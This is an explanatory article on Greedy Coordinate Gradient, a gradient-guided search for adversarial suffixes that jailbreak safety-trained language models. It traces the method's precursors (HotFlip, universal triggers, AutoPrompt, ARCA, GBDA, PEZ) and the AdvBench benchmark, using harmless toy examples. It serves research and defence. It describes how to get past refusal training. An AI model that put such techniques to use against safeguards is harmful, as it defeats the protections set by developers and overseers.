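# Greedy Coordinate Gradient: Gradient-Guided Search for Adversarial Suffixes on Language Models

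## Tokens, refusals and the attack setting

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) finds a short string of text that, when added after a request, makes a language model answer where its safety training would otherwise lead it to refuse. The search starts from an arbitrary string and changes it one piece at a time. It uses the model's gradients (derivatives that estimate how a small change in the input would change the output) to shortlist promising replacements, then measures a sample of them exactly to choose which one to keep. Zou, Wang and colleagues published the method in July 2023 in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, after sharing preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. People had written most earlier jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) by hand. GCG drew attention because it produced them automatically,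 and strings found on small open models also worked on several commercial chatbots of the time. *Claudini* (2026), a paper on AI agents that design attacks of this kind, counts more than 30 methods derived from GCG, and *Breadth Beats Depth* added another in September 2026.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* reports that the team had attacked Meta's open chatbot before Wang tried the attack on ChatGPT, where it worked, to their surprise. Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* on July 27 that the researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the attack earlier that week. All three companies said they were working on stronger safeguards. Somesh Jha, a security researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Google, called the paper "a game changer". The companies could block the specific strings the researchers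 had found, but the researchers knew of no way to block all such strings. Zou and colleagues published anyway, arguing that the added harm was small for the time being because any dedicated team could have rediscovered such simple techniques and hand-written jailbreaks already circulated widely. Metz reported that they withheld some suffixes.

### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Models like Llama, Meta's open family, have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, according to Zou, Wang and colleagues in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later account for general readers. Each token is numbered by its place in the vocabulary, but this number is only a label, and a neural network requires quantities it can multiply and add.

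The conversion takes two steps. The token number first becomes a one-hot vector: a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix then gives the token's embedding, the list of numbers by which the model represents it internally. The matrix has one row per vocabulary token, as *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) sets it out, and the single 1 picks out the right row. Take a toy vocabulary of four tokens with embeddings of two numbers each:

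| Token | One-hot vector | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| soup | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.3, −1.2) |
| bread | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.4, −1.0) |
| please | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.5) |
| ! | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0.1, 0.9) |

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, which the model learns in training along with its other weights. Tokens with related meanings tend to end up close together, like "soup" and "bread" here.

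In practice, software skips the multiplication and looks up the row. The one-hot form matters for GCG because it writes the choice of a token as a list of numbers, and one can take derivatives with respect to numbers. The difficulty is that not every vector corresponds to a token. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) yields an embedding halfway between "soup" and "bread", but no one can type it. An attacker who has to submit text can use only the four vectors in the table.

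At its output, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, known as the next-token distribution. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities are all positive and sum to 1. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write a text, the software picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it gives the same text every time, while sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities.

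### The chat template

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation for a widely used software library, explains that a chat model continues a single sequence of tokens. A chat template turns the conversation into that sequence, inserting control tokens that mark the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer, silently placed before the user's text), the user's messages and the assistant's replies. Many templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's reply. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering. The markers differ between models, and Hugging Face gives an example of two models that use different ones even though both are built on Mistral-7B.

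The user controls only the text of their own message in this sequence. GCG leaves the request in that message unchanged and adds a string after it. The model therefore processes the system prompt, the request, the added string, and then any markers that open the reply. The search can change only the added string, but it must run with the whole template in place because the system prompt and markers also affect the next-token distribution. A string optimized without them would be optimized for an input the chatbot never receives.

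### How refusals come about

Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a chat model into three stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, most of it from the web. Instruction tuning continues the same kind of training on instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment uses contexts with two possible continuations, one labeled as accepted and the other as rejected, usually by people, and trains the model to make the accepted one more likely. The model learns to refuse requests in this last stage. In the textbook's example, the context is a question about how to commit a financial crime, the accepted continuation declines to help, and the rejected one starts to explain.

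Alignment training shifts probability in the model's next-token distribution. After a forbidden request, openings such as "I'm sorry" become very likely and openings such as "Sure" very unlikely. The unlikely openings are still possible, though, and whatever the model learned about the subject in pretraining may well still be in its weights. Zou and colleagues cite a conjecture by Wolf and colleagues that any alignment process that weakens a behavior without completely removing it will remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts. They consider their own results consistent with the conjecture, which is a modest claim, since a few successful attacks on the models of 2023 cannot establish a statement about every possible training process. The conjecture does explain why an attacker would expect to find a prompt that works.

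### The loss

To search for a string automatically, the attacker needs a number that tells how close a given string comes to working. GCG uses the probability of a target string, usually an affirmative opening. Suppose that a developer has, for the sake of a harmless example, trained a model to refuse requests for soup recipes. The target might then be "Sure, here is a soup recipe". The model assigns a probability to each target token given everything before it, earlier target tokens included, and the probability of the whole string is the product of these:

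p(target | input) = p(t₁ | input) × p(t₂ | input, t₁) × p(t₃ | input, t₁, t₂) × …

With a target of only two tokens, let the model give the first a probability of 0.5 and the second, once the first is in place, 0.2. The joint probability is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The negative log-likelihood is minus the natural logarithm of that figure:

loss = −ln 0.1 = 2.30

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, here 0.69 for the first token and 1.61 for the second, which is easier to work with when a target has dozens of tokens and its probability is tiny. If a different suffix raised the second token's probability to 0.8, the joint probability would be 0.4 and the loss 0.92. A lower loss is better for the attacker, and a loss of zero means that the model is certain to produce the target. By contrast, a model that spread its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.4 per token.

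Developers minimize this same quantity in pretraining, apart from averaging over tokens, by changing the model's weights while the text stays fixed. A GCG attack instead minimizes it by changing part of the text, without altering the weights.

### What the attacker has and may do

An ordinary chat window does not show these probabilities or their derivatives. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters, and a black-box attacker as one who can only send queries and see what comes back. Some black-box interfaces return the model's scores, while others return only the final output. GCG needs white-box access, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model has. They can compute the exact probability of a refusal or an affirmative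 reply for any input. A company that serves its model only over the internet withholds this access, but the protection is incomplete because a string found on one model sometimes works on another, which is called transfer. NIST concludes that attackers can use open-weight models to attack closed ones.

The search produces a string called an adversarial suffix, which may consist of any tokens. Most suffixes look like gibberish. Older kinds of attack were more constrained. A change meant to fool an image classifier usually has to be too small for a person to notice. A change meant to fool a program that sorts documents by topic must not alter the document's actual topic, or the new answer would be correct. Zou and colleagues point out that jailbreaks have no such complication, because in theory no change to the input should make the model produce harmful content. Allowing any change also makes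 the search space very large. The original experiments used 20 adjustable tokens, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 there are roughly 10⁹⁰ suffixes of that length.

### Attack success rate and AdvBench

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which it succeeds. ASR depends on which requests are tested, whether the search already used them, and the judge, meaning the rule, person or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. Zou and colleagues optimized a single suffix to work on 25 requests, then reported a separate rate for 100 others that the search had not used.

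Existing benchmarks for attacks on language models covered narrower tasks, such as fooling a model that judges whether a review is favorable. So the team built its own benchmark, AdvBench, which contains two different tests.

The first, Harmful Strings, contains 500 pieces of text ranging from profanity and threats to misinformation and dangerous advice. They run from 3 to 44 tokens, with a mean of 16. The attacker has to find an input that makes the model output one of them exactly. There is no request to preserve, and in the 2023 experiments the adversarial tokens made up the entire user message. Success can be checked mechanically by comparing the output with the target. The test is demanding because every token has to be right. Under greedy decoding, each target token only has to be the most probable one at its position. Under sampling, a model that gave each token of a 16-token string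 a probability of 0.9 would produce the whole string less than one time in five.

The second test, Harmful Behaviors, has 500 instructions on the same themes as the first. Here the adversarial tokens follow the instruction as a suffix, and any response that makes a reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success, whatever its wording. The attacker looks for a single suffix that works on as many instructions as possible. Zou and colleagues compare this to red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its faults, whereas the strings in the first test measure how finely an attacker can control the output. The looser criterion requires judgment because models differ in how well they can carry out an instruction they attempt, so a person may have to decide whether a muddled answer was an attempt or an evasion. Researchers have since disagreed considerably about how to decide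 this.

A language model generated most of AdvBench. The team wrote 100 strings and 50 behaviors by hand, then repeatedly gave five randomly chosen examples to Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, an open model without refusal training, and prompted it for ten similar ones. A single model working from so few examples is likely to repeat itself, so the 500 behaviors probably cover considerably fewer than 500 distinct kinds of request, and a suffix that works on one behavior is more likely to work on its near-copies.

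## Ranking token swaps with gradients

The most direct way to improve a suffix would be to test every possible swap (replacement of one suffix token by another) and keep the best one. With 20 adjustable positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 swaps. Measuring the loss of each takes a forward pass, a full run of the model from input to output, and all of them would have to be measured again after each swap is made. Zou and colleagues rule this out as infeasible. They instead use gradients to guess which swaps to test with a forward pass. The guess takes very little computation, but it is often wrong.

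### The first-order estimate

A suffix token affects the loss only through its embedding. If the numbers in the embedding at position i could vary freely, the loss would change with each of them at the rate given by the gradient gᵢ. Moving the embedding by a small amount d would change the loss by about d · gᵢ, the sum of the products of their matching entries. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a curved function with its tangent at one point.

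Replacing token a by token b moves the embedding from e(a) to e(b), so d is the difference between the two:

change in loss ≈ (e(b) − e(a)) · gᵢ

One forward pass computes the loss, and one backward pass then works back through the network's layers to compute gᵢ for every position at once. Multiplying the embedding matrix by gᵢ gives a score e(b) · gᵢ for every token b in the vocabulary. This score is also the derivative of the loss with respect to b's entry in the one-hot vector, because an embedding is a one-hot vector times the embedding matrix. The scores at a position make up its token gradient. For a 20-token suffix, the attacker gets a 20 by 32,000 table of scores using roughly as much compute as three forward passes.

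### HotFlip

The estimate comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who used it to fool a classifier that read news articles character by character and sorted them into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. They described a flip of one character as a vector with −1 at the old character, 1 at the new one and 0 everywhere else. The slope of the loss along that vector is

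∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

where J is the classifier's loss on the correct label and x the one-hot vector of the character. This is the embedding formula in one-hot notation. Someone attacking a classifier wants the correct label to become less likely and so picks the flip with the largest estimated increase, whereas a GCG attacker looks for the largest decrease. HotFlip also handles insertions and deletions, by treating them as a series of flips in which the later characters of the word shift along.

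A single flip sometimes changed the model's label. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the label of an article about a township's anniversary from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. For longer series of flips, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at each step (ten in their experiments), computes new gradients for each, and continues with the series that have the highest total estimated gains. The number of model runs grows with the number of texts kept and the number of flips. Measuring every flip exactly would multiply that number by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet, a factor of 14,000 for 200 characters and an alphabet of 70.

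The attacker could change at most 10% of the characters in an article, and no change could produce another word in the vocabulary. The beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when success required a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9. When the required confidence was 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. A greedy search, which keeps only one text, did worse, particularly when the required confidence was high. The articles stayed readable. Crowd workers' median accuracy at naming the topic fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. When any wrong answer counted as a success, training the classifier on flipped texts cut the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%.

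Swapping whole words was much harder. With one or two swaps, Ebrahimi and colleagues could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 film reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. They required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, so that the review would keep its meaning, and they also barred changes to very common words. GCG has none of these constraints.

### A worked example

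Suppose the current token has the embedding (1, 0), the gradient at its position is (0.5, −1), and the current loss is 2.0. Swapping in A, the first of three candidates, changes the embedding by (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), so the predicted change in loss is (−1 × 0.5) + (1 × −1) = −1.5. The exact losses in the last column are assumed for the example.

| Candidate | Embedding | Move | Predicted change | Predicted loss | Exact loss |
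|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| B | (3, 3) | (2, 3) | −2.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| C | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

B ranks first because its predicted loss is zero. But B actually raises the loss to 2.3, so an attacker who trusted the ranking would end up with a worse suffix than before. Checking the actual loss of all three candidates takes three forward passes and leads the attacker to pick A.

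The errors grow with the length of the move. C is 0.5 away from the current embedding and its prediction is off by 0.1; A is 1.4 away and off by 0.6; B is 3.6 away and off by 2.3. The loss falls fastest along (−0.5, 1), and the cosine of the angle between that direction and the move (1 for a perfect match) is 0.95 for A, 0.89 for C and only 0.50 for B. B ranks first because it is far away, even though its direction is the worst of the three. *TAO-Attack* (2026) criticizes GCG because the dot product mixes the direction of a move with its size, so a long move in a poor direction can outrank a short one in a good direction. Several later variants correct the ranking for this.

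### The current token's own score

The GCG algorithm ranks candidates by e(b) · gᵢ alone, omitting the current token's term. In the example, the raw scores are −1 for A, −1.5 for B and 0 for C, while the current token scores 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives the predicted changes in the table, and the order stays B, A, C. The current token's score is the same for every candidate at a position, so it cannot affect their order. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) drops the term for this reason. Multiplying every score at a position by the same positive number also preserves the order, and *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* uses this fact when it substitutes a predicted gradient for the computed one.

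The omission can matter when comparing candidates at different positions. Suppose the current token at a second position has a raw score of −2 and a candidate D has −2.2. D ranks ahead of B by raw score, but its predicted change is only −0.2, compared with −2.0 for B, because the token D would replace already scored nearly as well.

A method that picks a single best pair of position and token therefore has to keep the subtraction, as HotFlip's formula does. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) also keeps it when applying HotFlip to a model's reasoning text, choosing the swaps that should most hinder another model from learning from that text. GCG can omit the subtraction because it makes a separate shortlist for each position and compares candidates from different positions by their exact losses.

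The current token's own score, which plain GCG ignores, holds some information about where to make a change. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,000 iterations of GCG and found that the swaps giving the lowest loss usually replaced tokens whose own score was positive. The formula suggests why, since it subtracts the current token's score, and subtracting a large positive number makes every predicted change at that position more favorable. Plain GCG chooses positions at random.

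### The objection from large jumps

The method assumes that the loss is nearly linear between two embeddings, so the slope at one predicts the loss at the other. It also assumes that swaps with good scores lower the loss. The second assumption is weaker, because the predictions could all overstate the improvement by a factor of two and still rank the candidates correctly.

The first premise looks doubtful, because a Taylor estimate is reliable near the point where the slope is computed, and replacing one token with another can move the embedding far from that point. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that make language models behave abnormally, traces errors in earlier gradient methods to tokens far from the current one. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about GCG. The terms that the estimate ignores depend on the distance between the two embeddings,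 and at long distances they can make the ranking wrong. When the estimate is poor, an attacker working on an image can take a smaller step, but in text the smallest possible step is the distance to the nearest token.

The second premise can fail even without long jumps if the gradients are misleading. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) demonstrates this with deliberately altered sentiment classifiers. On the original classifier, HotFlip could change the prediction for 31.7% of texts with a single swap. On one altered version, it needed two swaps to reach a similar share. On another, it wasted its first swaps on common words such as "the". Because these models were altered to make their gradients misleading, the results show only that the premise can fail, not how often it fails in ordinary models.

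The gradient is used only to shortlist token swaps. If a swap scores well but its exact loss is bad, the attacker discards it after one forward pass. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* acknowledges that its approximation "may be loose" and therefore tests the 50 best-scoring tokens at each position.

Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) measured how much such checks help in *White-to-Black*. They attacked a classifier of toxic comments with HotFlip and with a variant, HotFlip+, that uses gradients to prune the possible flips and then runs the classifier on many of those that remain. HotFlip+ needed 3.2 character flips on average to change the classifier's answer. Ordinary HotFlip needed 4.5 with a beam of ten texts and 13.8 with a beam of one, and random flips took 56.0. HotFlip+ took nearly three times as long per attack as HotFlip with a beam of ten. The averages also overstate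 how much the checks helped on most comments, because about 15% of the comments consisted mostly of repeated profanities and took many flips. On the rest, HotFlip+ needed 1.66 flips, against 2.16 for the beam of ten and 2.24 for the beam of one, while random flips still took 24.57. For most comments, then, using the gradient accounted for most of the reduction in flips, and exact checking added a modest improvement.

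Checking the exact loss can eliminate bad candidates from the shortlist, but it cannot recover a good token that the gradient ranking left out.

### How well the ranking predicts the loss

Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, compared the gradient's ranking of token swaps with the true ranking on dense retrievers, which are search systems that match queries to passages by comparing their embeddings. The gradient's first choice was the best swap 9% of the time, and its top ten included the best swap 58% of the time. This is far better than a random guess, which would find the best token in a vocabulary of 30,000 once in 30,000 tries, but a shortlist of ten would still miss the best swap about four times in ten.

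Li and colleagues report a much worse figure in *Faster-GCG*. They ran GCG with a single-token suffix for 100 steps, and at every tenth step compared the gradient's ranking of its top 64 candidates with their ranking by exact loss. The agreement was 0.044, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. Penalizing distant tokens raised it to 0.285. Li and colleagues conclude that the gradient ranking may exclude tokens that would lower the loss further, but their measurement can't establish this because it covers only tokens already on the shortlist. The top 64 are the best-scoring 0.2% of a 32,000-token vocabulary, and the order within that group could be close to random even if the group as a whole were far better than the rest. GCG doesn't depend on that order, because it draws from the shortlist without regard to rank.

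Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, looked further down the ranking, though with another objective. They searched for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For 50 such features, they drew candidates from the gradient's top 1,024 tokens and recorded which ones improved on the current prompt. The improvements were spread almost evenly over these ranks, but the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. When they instead drew tokens at random from the entire vocabulary, improvements were more common among the better-ranked tokens. The gradient also systematically gave very poor ranks to some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, which they found by sampling from the model's own next-token predictions.

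A ranking like this, poor on average but with a few excellent candidates near the top, suits a search that tests a large batch and keeps only the best. If 1% of the shortlisted swaps were good, a batch of 500 random draws from the shortlist would have a more than 99% chance of containing at least one good swap. The ranking would be less suited to HotFlip's original procedure, which follows the estimates without a large batch of exact checks.

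Su and colleagues tested whether the gradient is needed, given that the exact loss makes the final choice. They drew the shortlist at random from the vocabulary and kept the exact check. In one comparison, the random version needed 900 candidates per step to match what the gradient version achieved with 30, which made it 30 times slower. They also compared the two at 150 candidates per step, composing a 30-token passage over 2,000 steps and counting how often it reached the top 20 results for queries the search had not used. On a set of Google search queries, the gradient version succeeded for 66% of queries against a retriever named ANCE, and the random version for 31%. Against Contriever, an easier target, the figures were 91% and 80%, so a random shortlist can work well when many swaps help. Against the hardest of the five retrievers, the two versions succeeded for only 2.0% and 1.7% of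 queries.

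## Searches over tokens from 2019 to early 2023

HotFlip alters one given text, so each new text needs its own search. Between 2019 and early 2023, researchers adapted its gradient estimate to find phrases that work on many inputs, prompts that draw facts out of a model, and prompts that lead to a chosen output. Others ran gradient descent on mixtures of tokens instead of swapping tokens. GCG's search comes mostly from the swapping methods. In June 2023, a month before GCG appeared, the best of these methods failed more than 90% of the time against a safety-trained chat model.

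### One phrase for every input

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short sequences of tokens that push a model toward a chosen answer when added to any input from a dataset. Anyone can use such a trigger without access to the model, because a new input requires no new search. The quantity to minimize is the average loss over the dataset:

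average over all inputs of: loss(target answer, given trigger + input)

The search starts from a placeholder, such as the word "the" repeated. At each step it adds the current trigger to a batch of examples, computes the gradient at each trigger position for every example, and averages these gradients across the batch. It then uses HotFlip's formula to rank the vocabulary by the averaged gradient. Suppose one swap has predicted changes in loss of −3, 1, 1 and 1 on four examples, and another has −0.5 on all four. The second swap ranks higher because its average is −0.5 rather than 0, although the first swap would be far better for attacking the first example alone.

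The search goes through the trigger from left to right. At each position it tries the best-ranked tokens (20, for example), measures each resulting trigger's loss on the batch, and keeps the few best triggers. Trying several tokens instead of only the top-ranked one greatly improved an attack on a sentiment classifier. Keeping several triggers at once made little difference for classifiers but helped considerably against models that answer questions about a text.

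In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding a single word to the second sentence reduced accuracy on entailment examples from 89.94% to 0.55%. When the word was "nobody", one model classified 99.43% of these examples as contradictions. The search used gradients from two models, but the words it found worked about as well on a third.

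A much simpler method would have found good triggers for this task. "Nobody" is also the word most strongly associated with contradiction in the dataset. When Wallace and colleagues chose words by this association alone, three of the words each cut one model's accuracy on entailment examples to below 4%. The models had learned a shortcut from their training data, and the search found words that exploited it. On contradiction examples, where no such shortcut helped the attacker, accuracy fell by only 8 to 19 points on average.

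The search made a bigger difference on other tasks. A three-word trigger containing no words of obvious sentiment reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. In reading comprehension, the attacker inserted a false answer into the text and searched for words to surround it. The main target model then gave exactly that answer to between 32% and 48% of questions, depending on their type. Surrounding the false answer with words chosen by association worked only slightly better than inserting it alone.

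Wallace and colleagues also attacked GPT-2, a model that generates text. They used thirty racist sentences as targets and found a six-token trigger on the 117-million-parameter version. Of 100 texts the model generated after the trigger, 63 contained an explicitly racist statement. The rate was 58% on a version three times as large. Of their experiments, this one is most similar to GCG, but GPT-2 had no refusal training for the trigger to overcome.

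### AutoPrompt

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AUTOPROMPT*, used a similar search to find out what a model has learned in pretraining. A model fine-tuned on labeled film reviews may have learned to classify them from the labels, so they left the weights of BERT and RoBERTa unchanged. Both models learn in pretraining to fill in blanks in text, so the input consisted of a review, a few trigger tokens and a blank. The probability that the model gave to words such as "marvelous" in the blank counted toward a positive classification. They searched for the wording automatically because a badly worded prompt can hide what a model has learned.

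AutoPrompt improves one trigger position at a time:

1. Compute the gradient at that position over a batch of labeled examples.
2. Shortlist the tokens with the best scores, between 10 and 100 of them in the experiments.
3. Run the model with each shortlisted token on a second batch, and keep the token that makes the correct labels most probable.

The second batch makes it less likely that a token is chosen only because it suits the examples used to make the shortlist. The search finally returns the prompt that did best on another set of held-out examples. GCG uses the same loop of shortlisting and checking, but compares swaps at all positions in the same step.

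RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy on sentiment with the prompt AutoPrompt found, against 85.2% with a prompt written by hand. The gain was larger for BERT, from 63.2% to 82.3%. Fine-tuning did better than either kind of prompt, at 96.7% for RoBERTa and 93.5% for BERT. In a test of factual knowledge, BERT's first answer was correct 43.3% of the time, against 34.1% for the best earlier method that used a single prompt per type of fact. The prompts were mostly gibberish but contained some relevant words, such as "striker", "baseman" and "defensive" in the prompt for an athlete's position.

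Shin and colleagues treat such scores as a lower bound on a model's knowledge. However, the search uses labeled examples, and a prompt can carry information from them into the test, so they barred proper nouns and known answers from the factual prompts. They also found that when one label was much more common than the others, the prompts often just made that label more probable. The gains over hand-written prompts may therefore slightly overstate what the models had learned in pretraining. On two other tasks, one of them recognizing paraphrases, neither manual nor automatic prompts did much better than chance.

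### ARCA

Wallace and Shin and their colleagues fixed the desired answer in advance. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, wanted to find failures without specifying the exact output, such as a harmless prompt that leads to some toxic reply, or a French prompt that the model continues in English. Their method, Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent (ARCA), searches for the prompt x and the output o together. It maximizes

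φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

where φ scores how well the pair fits the description, p(o | x) is the probability that the model produces the output after the prompt, and λ sets the balance between them. The second term is needed because a pair is of no interest unless the model really gives that output. If p(o | x) is above one half, greedy decoding is certain to produce o, since every token in it must then have a probability above one half. In practice much lower probabilities were often enough.

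ARCA goes through the positions of the prompt and the output in turn, changing one token at a time. For output tokens, HotFlip's estimate misses part of the effect of a change. Suppose the current output is "hot soup" and ARCA is replacing "hot". A replacement v may be more or less likely than "hot" after the prompt, and it may also make "soup" more or less likely. The gradient with respect to the embedding of "hot" reflects only the effect on "soup". No token follows "soup", so the gradient of log p(o | x) with respect to its embedding is zero, even though some tokens would be far more probable there than others.

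Jones and colleagues therefore split the log-probability at position i:

log p(o | x) = log p(o₁ … oᵢ₋₁, v | x) + log p(oᵢ₊₁ … oₙ | x, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁, v)

The first part requires no approximation, because a single forward pass gives the exact probability of every candidate v at position i. Only the second part, and φ where necessary, needs the linear estimate. ARCA adds the two parts, shortlists the best 32 tokens, and computes the full objective for each.

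ARCA also changes the linear estimate. It averages the gradients computed with each of 32 random tokens at the position, instead of using the gradient at the current token. Jones and colleagues conjecture that this average is less noisy and approximates the loss better over the whole vocabulary.

One of their experiments isolated this change by fixing the output and searching only for a prompt that produces it, so the exact part could not affect the ranking. For three-token toxic outputs from GPT-2, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29%, and GBDA, a method based on mixtures of tokens, 4%. These rates exclude outputs that no run of any method produced. ARCA finished sooner than AutoPrompt, even though it computed 32 gradients per step and AutoPrompt computed one.

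ARCA's exact part matters when the search can also change the output. AutoPrompt never found a non-toxic prompt with a toxic completion, while ARCA found such pairs at every prompt and output length tested. Jones and colleagues had to score toxicity word by word in these searches, because searches that used a neural classifier returned non-toxic text that the classifier wrongly scored as toxic.

### GBDA and the Gumbel-softmax

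Gradient descent would be straightforward if the attacker could adjust a token gradually. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, made this possible by searching for a probability distribution over texts. The Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) keeps a table of scores with one row per position and one column per vocabulary token. A softmax turns each row into probabilities, and drawing one token from each row gives a text. GBDA adjusts the scores to make the average loss of these texts low.

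The random draw gets in the way, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the drawn token the same and occasionally replaces it with another. No useful derivative passes through such a step. GBDA replaces the draw with the Gumbel-softmax:

weight of token j = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ) / T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ) / T)

Here θⱼ is the token's score, gⱼ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and T is a temperature. With this noise, picking the token with the highest θⱼ + gⱼ is equivalent to sampling from the softmax of the scores. The formula replaces that choice with a set of weights, and the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. Every operation from the scores to the loss is now smooth, so gradient descent can adjust the scores.

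The toy vocabulary from the first section shows the effect of the temperature. The scores and noise are invented.

| Token | Score | Score plus noise | Weight at T = 1 | Weight at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| bread | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| please | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| ! | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

At T = 0.1 the model receives nearly the embedding of "soup". At T = 1 it receives (0.27, −0.87), which is not the embedding of any token. The attacker has to turn this mixture back into a token at the end, and two reasonable rules give different results. The token with the largest weight is "soup", but the one with the nearest embedding is "bread". Either token's loss may be far from the mixture's, and over a suffix of 20 tokens such errors can add up. A low temperature reduces the gap between the mixture and a real token, but most small changes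 in the scores then barely change the weights, so the gradient provides little guidance.

Some texts drawn from the finished distribution do not fool the model, so Guo and colleagues draw up to 100 and stop at the first that fools it. Converting the tokens to text and back can also change them. For example, the tokens "jui" and "cy" spell "juicy", which the tokenizer may then split into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens and did little harm to the attack.

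GBDA worked well on the classifiers of 2021. It reduced the accuracy of a BERT news classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%, while additional loss terms kept the text fluent and close in meaning to the original. But in experiments by Jones and colleagues, it almost always failed to make GPT-2 or the larger GPT-J produce a chosen output. Fooling a classifier is probably much easier. The search starts from a complete text, has to change only a few words, and succeeds with any wrong label, whereas producing a chosen phrase requires every output token to be right.

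### PEZ and projection

Researchers call a prompt made of real tokens a hard prompt and one made of freely adjustable embeddings a soft prompt. Soft prompts are easy to optimize, but nobody can type them into a chat window. A soft prompt can be converted into a hard one by replacing each of its vectors with the nearest token embedding, an operation called projection. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that projecting after optimization badly degrades performance. Gradient descent lowers the loss at the soft prompt, but the nearest tokens may lie well outside the region where the loss is low.

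Projecting after every gradient step avoids that but can stall the search. For example, suppose each embedding is a single number, with tokens at 0 and 1, and each gradient step moves 0.2 toward 1. Starting from 0, the search moves to 0.2, the projection returns it to 0, and the next step does the same. Larger steps would prevent this but require careful tuning.

Wen and colleagues' method, called PEZ, keeps both a soft and a hard version of the prompt. Each step has three parts:

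1. Project the soft prompt to the nearest tokens.
2. Compute the gradient at those tokens.
3. Apply the gradient to the soft prompt, which stays where the step leaves it.

In the example, the soft prompt moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token becomes 1. Small steps accumulate until they change a token, and the gradient always comes from a prompt that someone could type. The idea comes from training neural networks whose weights can take only a few values, where keeping a continuous copy of the weights had improved accuracy.

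PEZ found eight-token prompts for an image generator that reproduced the content of a given picture almost as well as an existing tool that used about 77 tokens. In sentiment classification with GPT-2 Large, it reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for the bare template and 93.4% for a soft prompt. Restricting the prompt to real tokens therefore lowered accuracy by about five points. PEZ did no better on this test than two other gradient methods that project after every step, which scored 87.6% and 88.3%. One of them was a version of AutoPrompt without exact checks, because Wen and colleagues thought the full method required too much computation. Unlike soft prompts, the hard prompts could be used on other models, whose embeddings may differ in length and meaning.

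At each step, AutoPrompt and ARCA compare the exact losses of many possible swaps, which lets them reject tokens whose benefit the gradient overestimates. GBDA and PEZ don't make this comparison, so their steps take little compute, but they have no equivalent way to reject those tokens.

### The failure against chat models

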